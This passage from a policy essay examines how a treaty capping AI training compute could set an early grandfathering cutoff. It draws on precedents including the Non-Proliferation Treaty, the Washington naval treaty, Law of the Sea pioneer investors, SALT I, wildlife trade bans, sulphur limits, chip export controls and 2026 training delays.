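A company that missed the cutoff could try to produce a contract with an earlier date. The IRS faced a dispute of this kind over a 1986 law that ended an investment tax credit but kept it for projects under contract by 31 December 1985. A company claimed the credit for a new system at one of its divisions, but the IRS refused because the company had not shown that any contract existed by that date, and the alleged contract was not written or binding then. The case shows the value of making the claimant prove the date, though it does not show that anyone forged a document.

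Bank payments and entries in audited accounts are harder to backdate than a signature. A treaty could also require developers to deposit their contracts with a regulator within a few days of the announcement, which would leave little time to fabricate one. The wind and solar rules don't require this.

Contracts within a corporate group are a bigger problem, because even a genuine contract may not commit the group to the project. Google makes AI chips, rents them out through its cloud business and trains its own models on them. If one part of Google contracted with another for a large training run and then cancelled, any damages would stay within the group, so nobody would have a reason to enforce the contract even if it were legally enforceable.

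The wind and solar tax notice lets a company order parts from an outside manufacturer under a master contract and assign some of them to an affiliate that will own a wind farm. This is fairly safe because the group owes money to an outsider. But if a developer sells only the equipment to an unrelated company, the buyer cannot count the seller's earlier work. Without a similar restriction, AI developers could trade exempt training slots, and the company with the largest plans would buy them.

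Companies might also separate briefly to make a contract look independent. In its 2020 depreciation rules, the IRS addressed chains of sales designed to hide a link between buyer and seller. Each buyer must check its relationship with both the immediate seller and the original owner. The parties count as related if they were linked either just before the first sale or when the buyer acquired the property. A compute treaty could apply the same test to cloud companies and the developers they partly own, or refuse to count contracts between companies in the same group.

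### Compensation instead of an exemption

Governments could also apply the cap to every unfinished run and compensate developers for their losses. For Egret, the loss would be at most the $56 million cost of the run, and less if the cloud company could rent the chips to someone else. That is far less than the billions an exempt model might be worth under a cap, and the treaty would not have to allow another model above the limit.

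Compensating developers for general compute contracts could cost much more. If the cap reduced demand for chips and their rental price fell from $2 to $1.50 an hour, Saltmarsh's cloud contract would lose about $2.2 billion in value, and many developers would hold such contracts at once. Governments would have to decide whether to cover only the direct costs of cancelled runs or also this fall in value, and developers would probably ask for lost profits as well. Kaplow's objection that compensation encourages people to ignore risk applies here too, though it is weaker if governments pay only for commitments made before the announcement.

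Germany paid compensation for closing its nuclear power stations early. Parliament extended their permitted lifetimes in late 2010, then withdrew the extension after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the closures, but said the operators deserved compensation for some lost electricity production and for investments they had made in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

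## Can a treaty set a cutoff earlier than its own entry into force?

International law lets states agree to a cutoff earlier than the treaty's entry into force, and they have done so several times. Their agreement is necessary because no institution can impose a backdated rule on sovereign states the way a parliament can impose a backdated tax law on everyone in the country. If governments announce a compute cap and make the announcement date the cutoff, it works only if each state later joins the treaty and accepts a date from before the treaty bound it.

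### Past training and present use

The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). According to Wikipedia's article on the convention, 118 states had ratified it by February 2026. The United States has not, but it treats many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to an act that took place, or a situation that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state. The parties can agree otherwise. Article 4 applies the same principle to the convention itself, which covers only treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them.

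In the earlier example, Heron's training ended before the cap entered into force, so under Article 28 the treaty normally doesn't apply to that training. But the company still holds the weights and runs the model, and Article 28 does not protect a situation that continues. If the treaty bans running any model above the cap, the ban applies to Heron from 1 June 2028 unless the negotiators add a clause exempting it. An early cutoff narrows that exemption, so it isn't retroactive in the sense of Article 28, even though it refers to a date in the past.

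National courts have made a similar distinction. In 1917 the American state of Georgia banned the possession of alcohol, even if the owner had bought it legally. A sheriff seized the private stock that a man named Samuels had bought before the ban. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), the US Supreme Court upheld the seizure because the law penalised keeping alcohol after the ban rather than buying it earlier. Samuels received no compensation. Courts in other countries might be less strict with owners. The German court, for example, required compensation for some losses from the nuclear closures.

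Punishing a company for the training itself would be much harder. The states would have to write retroactive effect into the treaty, and many constitutions and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbid criminal penalties for acts that were lawful at the time.

The distinction also means that an early cutoff has almost no effect if the treaty restricts only training. If Scher and colleagues moved the grandfathering date in their draft from entry into force to the announcement, Egret's developer could still sell the model. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to restrict the use or possession of models above the cap, as Miotti's draft does.

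### What signature and provisional application add

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before ratifying it. This duty begins at signature, so it does not cover the months between announcement and signature, when developers could do most of their front-running. In the earlier example, Egret finishes training a month before the states sign on 1 December 2027.

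Even after signature, it is hard to tell which acts would defeat a compute cap. Lawyers often give the example of a state that signs a treaty to hand over a work of art and then destroys it before ratifying. A single large training run is less clear-cut. If the cutoff is entry into force, the treaty itself will exempt the resulting model, so training it can hardly defeat the treaty's purpose. Publishing the weights of a very large model would be closer to destroying the artwork, because neither can be undone.

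A signatory can also end the duty with a short letter. On 6 May 2002, the United States told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court and had no legal obligations from signing the court's treaty sixteen months earlier. For a state that has ratified, the duty lasts only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed", a term the convention does not define.

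Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it separately. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never formally entered into force, but its members applied it provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. This arrangement grandfathered members' existing laws that conflicted with a large part of the agreement. In 1949, members settled that "existing" meant existing on 30 October 1947, two months before provisional application began.

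A state that breaches a provisionally applied treaty can owe large damages. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, never ratified it, and gave notice in 2009 that it would not join. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that the treaty had applied provisionally in the meantime and awarded former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion.

If the states in the Heron example applied the cap provisionally from signature, they could stop new training runs six months sooner. This still wouldn't cover the nine months between the announcement and signature. A state could also normally end provisional application by giving notice that it won't join.

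### Other states and private companies

An announcement can sometimes bind the state that makes it, but it can't bind other states. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had committed itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But if Britain announced a cutoff of 1 March 2027, an American company could start a large training run on 2 March, and the American government would have no duty under international law to stop it.

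If the United States joined later, it could accept the British date, and the company would then lose its exemption for that model. It could also demand a later date as a condition of joining, and a country with many large models would have a good chance of getting one. Scher and colleagues propose pressuring outsiders by denying them AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This is more likely to work on a small country than on one that designs or makes the chips.

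Because only national law binds companies, Article I of the same draft requires each state to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Some constitutions let a treaty take effect directly in national courts, but legislatures usually pass a statute to restrict companies, which can add further delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the United States from 29 April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to private companies until October 1998.

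This is another reason to write a common date into the treaty, as the model rules for the global minimum tax did. Otherwise a legislature that acts eighteen months late could exempt every model its own companies had trained by then.

### The nuclear date of 1 January 1967

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nuclear-weapon states may not help others get nuclear weapons. All other members may not make or acquire them and must accept inspections. Article IX, as printed in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

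American and Soviet negotiators included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 in the identical drafts they presented in August 1967, so the date was almost eight months in the past when most governments first read it. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Five countries had tested a nuclear device by the cutoff: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China was the most recent, in October 1964, and no other country tested one until India in May 1974. Any cutoff between those two tests, including the date of entry into force, would have produced the same list. The negotiators wanted to fix the number of nuclear powers at five, and a date in the past meant that no other country could qualify by testing a device in response.

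A later cutoff might have changed what governments did. India could separate plutonium from 1964, and in October of that year Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic programme, said it could explode a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. If the cutoff had been entry into force, India would have had until March 1970 to test a device and join as a recognised nuclear power, though nobody can know whether it would have tried.

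Requiring an explosion also mattered, because other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion but can't easily date the secret assembly of a bomb. Israel reportedly assembled its first devices in 1967, a few months after the cutoff, and has never openly tested one. If manufacture alone had been enough, governments might still be arguing about whether Israel met the cutoff.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). India abstained, according to the voting list from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency. Its diplomats argued that the treaty placed the main burdens on countries without nuclear weapons while five others could keep theirs and build more. India also wanted the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, and it worried about China, which had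 defeated it in a border war in 1962. These were objections to having two classes of state, so moving the cutoff by a year or two would not have met them unless India had tested first.

India never joined the NPT. It called its 1974 explosion peaceful, then tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The UN Security Council responded that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The cutoff had held for 31 years, partly because it is hard to change. Under Article VIII, a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, must approve any amendment, so each of the five can block an amendment that would add a sixth.

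The date limited what states could possess after they joined. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. It had not broken the treaty by building them, but it could not have kept them as a member. Egret's developer would be in a similar position if its country joined a compute treaty with an announcement cutoff.

States that stayed out of the treaty faced milder consequences. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India for civilian use, giving India much of what the treaty had offered to states that gave up the bomb.

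### The battleship Mutsu

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building ever larger battleships to keep up with one another. On 12 November 1921, the first day of the Washington naval conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised delegates by presenting a complete plan to stop this. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains the plan's text and President Harding's welcome.

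Hughes proposed that no navy should build capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for at least ten years. The three navies would also scrap many of the ships they had. Hughes offered to give up 15 unfinished American ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. For smaller warships, the plan set an explicit cutoff of 11 November 1921, the day before the speech. A navy could complete any ship whose keel it had laid by then. That cutoff never took effect for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The New Zealand delegate Salmond (1922) reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the powers could not agree on total limits for them.

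For capital ships, Hughes listed by name what each navy would keep. His list for scrapping included Japan's new battleship Mutsu, marked "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished. But the Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before the speech. Japanese newspapers therefore argued that it was a completed ship, according to Papers Past's *Armaments*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 21 November 1921. Scrapping it would also have been very unpopular, because donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of it, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog.

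The talks reached deadlock on 30 November, according to Navy General Board, another naval history site. Hughes's plan left each of the three navies with one battleship of the newest kind, built after the Battle of Jutland in 1916 exposed weaknesses in older designs, but keeping Mutsu would give Japan two. On 12 December Hughes told the British and Japanese delegates, Arthur Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō, that if Japan kept Mutsu, the other two navies would have to build as well.

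They reached a bargain two days later. Japan kept Mutsu and gave up Settsu, an older ship that Hughes had let it keep. The United States could finish Colorado and West Virginia but would then scrap two older battleships. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons but would then scrap four older ones. Balfour had wanted two larger ships of a design Britain had ordered a few weeks before the conference. Navy General Board describes those orders as bargaining chips that the Treasury never meant to pay for.

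Austen Chamberlain, speaking for the government, told the Commons the following May that Japan's insistence on keeping Mutsu had left Britain "no alternative" but to build (Hansard, 1922). An exemption for one disputed ship had led to exemptions for four more. The five ships totaled about 169,000 tons, and Britain had not begun building its two when Hughes spoke. Under a compute treaty, if one country won an exemption for a model that narrowly missed the cutoff, its rivals could likewise demand the right to finish their own training runs or start new ones.

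The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it entered into force on 17 August 1923. The final text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), used different dates for different things:

- The ban on laying down new capital ships ran for ten years from 12 November 1921, with listed exceptions.
- Aircraft carriers that existed or were under construction on that day counted as experimental, and navies could replace them at any age.
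- Fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands had to stay as they were on the day of signature.
- For existing capital ships, the treaty used a list of names and no date at all.

Hughes had proposed counting the ten years from signature. Counting them from the speech instead ended the ban three months sooner, so the earlier date was more lenient here. Listing the exempt ships by name removed any doubt about which ones they were, but only because the three governments had already settled the argument over Mutsu. Negotiators could list exempt AI models the same way if they knew which models existed.

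No government had a legal duty to stop building in November 1921. Within a week, Britain told its shipbuilders that it would make no further commitments for new warships. According to the Papers Past report, in the same week Japan launched the battleship Kaga, which was on Hughes's scrap list, and the United States launched West Virginia. The conference later passed a separate resolution, reprinted by the U.S. Naval War College (1921), on selling ships before ratification.

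Kaga also shows that a ship or model denied an exemption can keep some of its value. The treaty let navies convert a few ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers. Japan converted Kaga, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Similarly, a developer barred from selling a large model might use it to train a smaller one, unless the treaty also forbade that.

The limits worked well at first. Over the next five years, navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. But in January 1936, Japan walked out of the talks on renewing the limits.

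### Seabed investors and the $30 million test

The deep ocean floor holds nodules, which are lumps of ore rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1970s companies and governments spent heavily exploring for them while a UN conference negotiated who would be allowed to mine them. The conference adopted its Convention on the Law of the Sea on 30 April 1982 and opened it for signature on 10 December, but the convention did not enter into force until 16 November 1994.

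Governments that had backed exploration wanted their investment protected before they would accept a new international authority over the seabed. The conference therefore adopted Resolution II, which created the status of "pioneer investor". According to UN Digital Library's *Pioneer Investors*, this went to states and enterprises that had spent at least $30 million on the nodules before January 1983. At least a tenth of the money had to be spent on locating and surveying a particular area. The resolution named France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four international groups of companies as potential pioneer investors. Developing countries had two more years to reach $30 million.

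A registered investor gained the exclusive right to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority for a later mining permit. In return, it had to identify a second area of equal value that the new authority could use. Its government also had to sign the convention, so the exemption gave states a reason to join.

Unlike the nuclear cutoff, the mining cutoff fell after the text was public. An investor that had spent $25 million by April 1982 had eight months to spend the $5 million more it needed to qualify. Even so, the $30 million threshold was much harder to meet with a token effort than the 5% rule for American solar farms. The conference could also be generous because nobody was close to mining on a commercial scale.

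A preparatory commission registered India in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union that December. It later relaxed the deadlines for some latecomers. It registered China and a largely East European group in 1991, then South Korea in August 1994, three months before the treaty entered into force. In practice, this moved the cutoff for these latecomers much closer to the date of entry into force.

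The United States refused to sign the convention, and American companies could rely instead on a 1980 US law that offered them exploration licences. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up, reports that commercial mining has still not begun in the area it controls. The arrangement protected early investors through a twelve-year gap, but they have never used the most valuable right it gave them, so we don't know whether other countries would have respected their priority if mining had become profitable.

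### Missile launchers in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement on 26 May 1972. Under Article I, neither side could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The agreement entered into force on 3 October, so the cutoff came 36 days after signature and 94 days before the agreement became binding. Each side could finish any launcher it had already begun. For missile submarines, the limits started from the numbers in service and under construction on the day of signature.

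The United States had not added to its 1,054 land-based launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union had built up to about 1,600. A freeze near the date of signature stopped that growth without forcing either side to destroy new launchers. The Americans could accept fewer launchers because they were ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The agreement gives no reason for choosing 1 July over the day of signature.

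The agreement's text would have let either side start dozens of launchers in those 36 days. But the two delegations had promised to observe the agreement from signature, and American satellites could see large construction sites. A burst of Soviet digging that June might have persuaded Congress to reject the deal. A government that rushes to build before a treaty's cutoff risks losing the treaty it negotiated. A single AI company has less to fear from rushing, since it might be glad to see the cap fail.

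The freeze on launchers largely held, though the parties argued over what counted as a launcher. In 1973 American officials noticed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design and asked whether they were missile launchers begun after the cutoff. The Soviet Union replied that they were underground command posts, and the United States eventually accepted this. Inspectors of a compute cap could face the same problem with a cluster whose owner says it only serves users.

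The agreement fixed the number of launchers at the cutoff but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both sides added warheads, which increased the threat from each launcher. Developers could respond similarly to a cap on training compute by improving their exempt models with better methods that use little extra training.

### How much weight the precedents can bear

The table sets the dates side by side. The last column counts the months from the cutoff to entry into force.

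| Agreement | Cutoff | Signed or opened for signature | Entry into force | Qualifying event | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1 January 1967 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | Exploding a nuclear device | 38 |
| Washington naval treaty | 12 November 1921 | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | Laying the keel of a capital ship, with listed exceptions | 21 |
| Law of the Sea, Resolution II | 1 January 1983 | 10 December 1982 | 16 November 1994 | Spending $30 million | 142 |
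| SALT I | 1 July 1972 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Starting to build a launcher | 3 |

States can legally agree on a cutoff earlier than a treaty's entry into force, as they did for unfinished factories in the Montreal Protocol, and can even choose a date before signature. Agreeing on the date is harder politically, because a government that could block the treaty may have a model that just misses it.

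Only the nuclear and naval cutoffs fell before their treaties were signed. No country tested its first bomb within two years of the nuclear cutoff, before or after, so none could argue that it had just missed the date. In the naval talks, Japan did argue for a borderline ship, Mutsu, and won, and the number of exempt ships went up. This is only one case, and it gives Japan's critics little support because the navy had commissioned Mutsu before Hughes spoke. It is still the closest precedent for an announcement cutoff under pressure.

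Each date was also fairly favorable to the states that mattered most. The NPT's main drafters both qualified as nuclear-weapon states under its cutoff, and the Soviet Union kept its larger number of launchers under the 1972 agreement. An AI cutoff would be harder to agree on than any of these if it left one of the two leading countries with far fewer exempt models than the other.

The sample is biased too, because all four agreements took effect. Any treaty that negotiators abandoned because they could not settle its cutoff would not appear in the table. We also don't know what governments would have done under a later date, so we can't work out from these cases how many bombs, ships or launchers an early cutoff prevented.

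Agreement was easier because few governments were involved. SALT I had two parties, the Washington Naval Treaty had five, and two governments drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date. A compute treaty led by the United States and China might have a similar advantage. But governments owned the battleships and missiles, and Britain could halt work on its new ships within a week because the government had ordered them. Private companies train most large AI models, and until a national law stops them, they can judge for themselves whether the announced date will ever apply.

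## Does long public negotiation lead people to act before the rule arrives?

Whether people act early depends on what the rule covers. Dealers have rushed to import rare reptiles before a trade ban, but American power companies did not, on the whole, burn more coal in the four years before a new limit on sulphur pollution. The differences between these cases give some idea of what AI developers would do while governments negotiated a compute cap.

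### Reptiles and mammals before a trade ban

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) requires export permits for species on one list and bans international commercial trade in species on a stricter list. A government that wants to move a species to the stricter list must submit a proposal at least 150 days before the meeting that votes on it. If two thirds of the members agree, the ban normally starts 90 days after the meeting. The proposal is public, so dealers have about eight months or more to act before the ban starts.

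In a 2007 commentary for Nature, Philippe Rivalan of the University of Paris-Sud and colleagues studied legal trade in the interval before a wildlife trade ban takes effect. According to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, they put the interval at 240 to 420 days and found that trade tended to rise as dealers tried to beat the deadline. A ban can also make existing stock more valuable. The price of rhino horn on the South Korean market rose by 400% in the two years after a ban.

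Kleinmann's tortoise is an extreme case. Dealers sold about 2,800 of them in 1994, the year before the ban, which was half the estimated number of adults, according to The Wire's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?* CITES restricts trade between countries, so a buyer who had already imported a tortoise could usually keep it. A compute cap with its cutoff at entry into force would similarly let developers keep models they had trained before that date.

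An increase in trade before a ban does not prove that the ban caused it. Governments often propose bans because trade in a species is growing, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Rivalan and colleagues also measured imports rather than wild populations, and said that fieldwork would be needed to establish the harm, according to The Student Zone's *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007).

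Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union told reporters that the many proposals on elephants since 1989 had not caused similar jumps in illegal trade. This doesn't contradict Rivalan's result, which concerned legal trade. But dealers may well take less notice of a proposal when they have seen earlier ones fail.

Economists led by Hugo Mialon of Emory University examined all 41 mammal and 20 reptile species that received CITES bans between 1979 and 2018. They found large spikes in legal trade before the reptile bans but not before the mammal bans, according to Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*. Compared with having no ban, a ban was associated with a decrease of up to 17% in the probability that a mammal species was endangered or worse, and an increase of up to 42.6% in that probability for reptiles.

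The procedure was the same for reptiles and mammals, so advance notice cannot be the whole explanation. Mialon and colleagues suggest that dealers can catch and ship reptiles more easily, since most of the mammals were many times heavier. If they are right, a rush requires people who can act within the notice period. The evidence that the spikes caused the later decline is weaker. The study included only 20 reptile species and had no historical data on other conservation measures. Reptiles in the pet trade also survive transport less well than mammals.

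Mialon recommends banning trade earlier, while a species is only near threatened, because prices are high and last-minute trade is most intense when only a few animals are left.

### Coal before the sulphur limits

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law capping American power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The cap first applied in January 1995, to 263 older generating units that federal limits had not covered. Mine owners therefore had more than four years' notice that high-sulphur coal would become harder to sell.

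The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that this kind of notice can increase pollution, an outcome known as the green paradox. Mine owners who expect to sell less later will try to sell more now, which lowers the price and leads power plants to burn more. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012; final version published in a journal in 2014), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf tested the idea with monthly records of coal deliveries to about 400 power plants from 1986 to 1994. They compared the plants that the cap would cover in 1995 with other plants in the same states, many of which had little freedom to burn dirtier coal because of older federal rules.

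The price of coal did fall on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract. It was about 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. But the plants facing the cap didn't burn significantly more coal than the comparison plants. From 1991, the coal they bought on the spot market was also roughly 5 to 7% cleaner relative to the comparison plants' coal. They seem to have been preparing for the cap instead of burning more or dirtier coal before it took effect.

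As the theory predicts, plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by about 14 to 17% relative to the other plants facing the cap. But most plants had long contracts with mines, so they couldn't take much advantage of a lower price.

The result for prices is less secure than the one for quantities, because Di Maria and colleagues had a comparison group for the amount of coal and its sulphur content but could only compare prices from one year to another. They allowed for transport costs, the price of natural gas and other factors, but something else could still have lowered coal prices around 1990.

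The paper answers the question in its title with a "rather resounding 'no'" but warns against applying the answer too widely. Most of the plants already ran close to full capacity, and expanding an old power station for a four-year advantage made little sense. Some states also required plants to get advance approval from regulators for their plans to meet the cap, and plants in those states cleaned up sooner.

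The law also had an early cutoff. It based power companies' allowances on their fuel use from 1985 to 1987, before the president proposed the cap, so they had no reason to burn extra coal to win a larger allowance. A company that burned more coal in 1993 also had no lasting benefit from it in 1995, whereas an AI developer that trained a large model before a late cutoff would still have the model. The lack of a rush to burn coal is therefore weak evidence of what that developer would do.

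### Why a government might want its developers to run ahead

Companies act before a rule arrives so that they can keep a product. A government may let them so that it can bargain from a stronger position. Beccherle and Tirole (2010) use a mathematical model to make this argument about pollution in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, which a journal published the following year.

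The model has two regions and two periods. In the first period, each region chooses an environmental policy, knowing that the two will negotiate in the second. A lax policy in the first period makes it more expensive to cut pollution in the second. If the talks fail, each region considers only the harm its pollution does to itself. If they succeed, the regions choose the pollution levels that are best for them jointly, and one can pay the other to accept the deal.

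An example with invented numbers shows the effect of delay. Suppose each region has 100 polluting factories. In each period, cleaning up the first factory costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on. Each factory still polluting at the end does $20 million of harm to each region.

| Situation | Cleaned in period 1 | Cleaned in period 2 | Still polluting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty at the start | 40 | 40 | 20 |
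| Treaty delayed to period 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| No treaty | 20 | 20 | 60 |

With a treaty at the start, each region counts the full $40 million of harm per factory and cleans 40 factories in each period. If the treaty is delayed, cleaning one more factory in the first period still prevents $40 million of harm, but half of that benefit goes to the other region. The other region would get its half even if the talks later failed, so it won't pay for it in the deal. The first region therefore cleans only 20 factories in the first period, and twice as many factories still pollute after the treaty.

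Beccherle and Tirole identify three effects. The first, which they call brinkmanship, is that a region that pollutes more makes a breakdown of the talks worse for the other side, which will then accept a less favourable deal. The second is effort substitution. Because a region's share of the deal depends partly on how it would do without one, and it would pollute more without one, early investment in clean equipment is worth less to it. The third is that one region's pollution pushes the others to cut theirs, which happens only if each additional tonne does more harm than the last.

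They show that a delayed treaty always leaves more pollution in the second period than an immediate one. Under some conditions it leaves even more than there would have been with no negotiation, though not in the example above.

A government negotiating a compute cap could reason the same way. If its companies own the largest models, a breakdown in the talks would hurt its rivals more, so it could demand more for signing. An announcement cutoff wouldn't remove this incentive to build early, because the government might use the new models to argue for a later cutoff, much as Japan used the battleship Mutsu to win a larger fleet.

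This argument is theoretical and uses no data on what states have done. In the model, the second-period talks always succeed, so a region never loses the treaty by polluting more. A real government might lose a treaty by acting this way, which is one reason the Soviet Union had to be careful in the weeks before the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. In addition, private companies decide how large to make most AI models, so a government that wanted a stronger bargaining position would have to persuade or pay them.

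### Dutch chipmaking machines in 2023

Chinese purchases of equipment for making AI chips are a closer parallel to a compute cap. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that ASML would soon need a licence to export some of its advanced machines. It published the rule on 30 June, and the rule took effect on 1 September. The government also let ASML ship affected machines to China until the end of the year, so Chinese buyers had almost ten months from the announcement.

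ASML's quarterly results look at first like a clear case of front-running.

| Quarter | ASML's sales of machines (€ billion) | Chinese share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 5.3 | 8% | 0.4 |
| April–June 2023 | 5.6 | 24% | 1.3 |
| July–September 2023 | 5.3 | 46% | 2.4 |
| October–December 2023 | 5.7 | 39% | 2.2 |
| January–March 2024 | 4.0 | 49% | 1.9 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.8 | 49% | 2.3 |

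ASML's sales to China grew almost sixfold between the first and third quarters of 2023. However, its finance chief said most of the machines it delivered to China in the third quarter had been ordered in 2022 or earlier. ASML had met less than half of Chinese demand over the previous two years because customers elsewhere wanted the same machines. When some of those customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML had machines to spare for China.

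Most of the machines were also older models that the new rule did not cover. ASML estimated in January 2024 that export controls would affect 10 to 15% of its Chinese sales. It sold €6.4 billion there in 2023, so that share would be about €0.6 billion to €1 billion. The rush to buy the restricted machines was probably no larger than this, and some of those sales would have happened anyway.

Sales stayed at around €2 billion a quarter after the deadline, though they should have dropped if buyers had only moved their purchases forward. Chinese chipmakers might have kept buying because they feared wider controls, and the Dutch government did extend its licence rule to two older models in September 2024. But the chipmakers were also building many factories for ordinary chips, with government support, and would have needed a lot of machines even without controls.

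The order dates don't completely rule out front-running either. The United States had been pressing the Dutch government for tighter controls well before March 2023, so a Chinese company could have placed an order in 2022 partly to get ahead of them. A better test would compare orders for restricted and unrestricted machines month by month, but ASML doesn't publish those figures.

### Memory and AI chips in 2024 and 2025

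The evidence of stockpiling is stronger for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling it from Samsung because they expected US restrictions. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The US government published the restrictions on 2 December and required companies to comply by the end of the month.

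SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that Huawei had accumulated about 13 million stacks before the ban, though Huawei has not confirmed the figure. Huawei's 910C processor uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million processors, far more than Huawei made in 2024. Ordinary growth in demand can't easily explain buying several years' supply at once.

The threat of restrictions led these buyers to act early, even though it had no official date for most of 2024. They could do so because memory is easy to store and they could still use it if the restrictions never came.

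The evidence for AI processors is more mixed. Nvidia's sales to China rose by about two thirds in the year to January 2025, but its worldwide sales more than doubled, so someone looking only at China could easily mistake ordinary growth for stockpiling. The comparison doesn't rule out stockpiling, though, because American controls were already holding back sales to China.

In early 2025, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in three months, according to The Information, a technology news site. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier American limits, and news reports suggested that the new administration might restrict it too. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its popular R1 model that January, and many companies wanted chips to run it. It is not possible to tell from the orders alone how much each reason contributed.

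Most of the orders arrived too late, because on 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, effective immediately. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter that ended that month and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. In October 2023, the government had published new chip controls with a 30-day delay, then told Nvidia six days later that they applied immediately. Treaty negotiators could rarely impose a rule with so little warning.

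Rushing can also prove unnecessary. In January 2025 the Biden administration published limits on exports of AI chips to most of the world and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that date, so buyers that had hurried only to beat the deadline had bought earlier than they needed to.

Chinese buyers also had less to lose by acting early than an American AI developer would. A foreign government already meant to restrict them, so they had little reason to worry about its opinion. A developer that openly rushed to beat its own government's planned cap might provoke a stricter rule.

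### The delays of autumn 2026

AI developers had plenty of warning in 2026 that governments might limit their work. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. A week later *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made tentative proposals for American rules. Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September.

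Two leading developers then slowed down. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the main run before any post-training, by at least six weeks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the run will now start in January 2027.

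These delays don't test whether public debate leads developers to rush. No government had published a cap or a cutoff, so there was no exemption to rush for, and President Trump's opposition made a binding cap unlikely. The developer's formula from earlier predicts no rush under those conditions, so the absence of one is consistent with public debate causing rushes in other cases and with it never causing them.

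Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, which means training it to behave as intended. Neither reason had anything to do with a future cutoff. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

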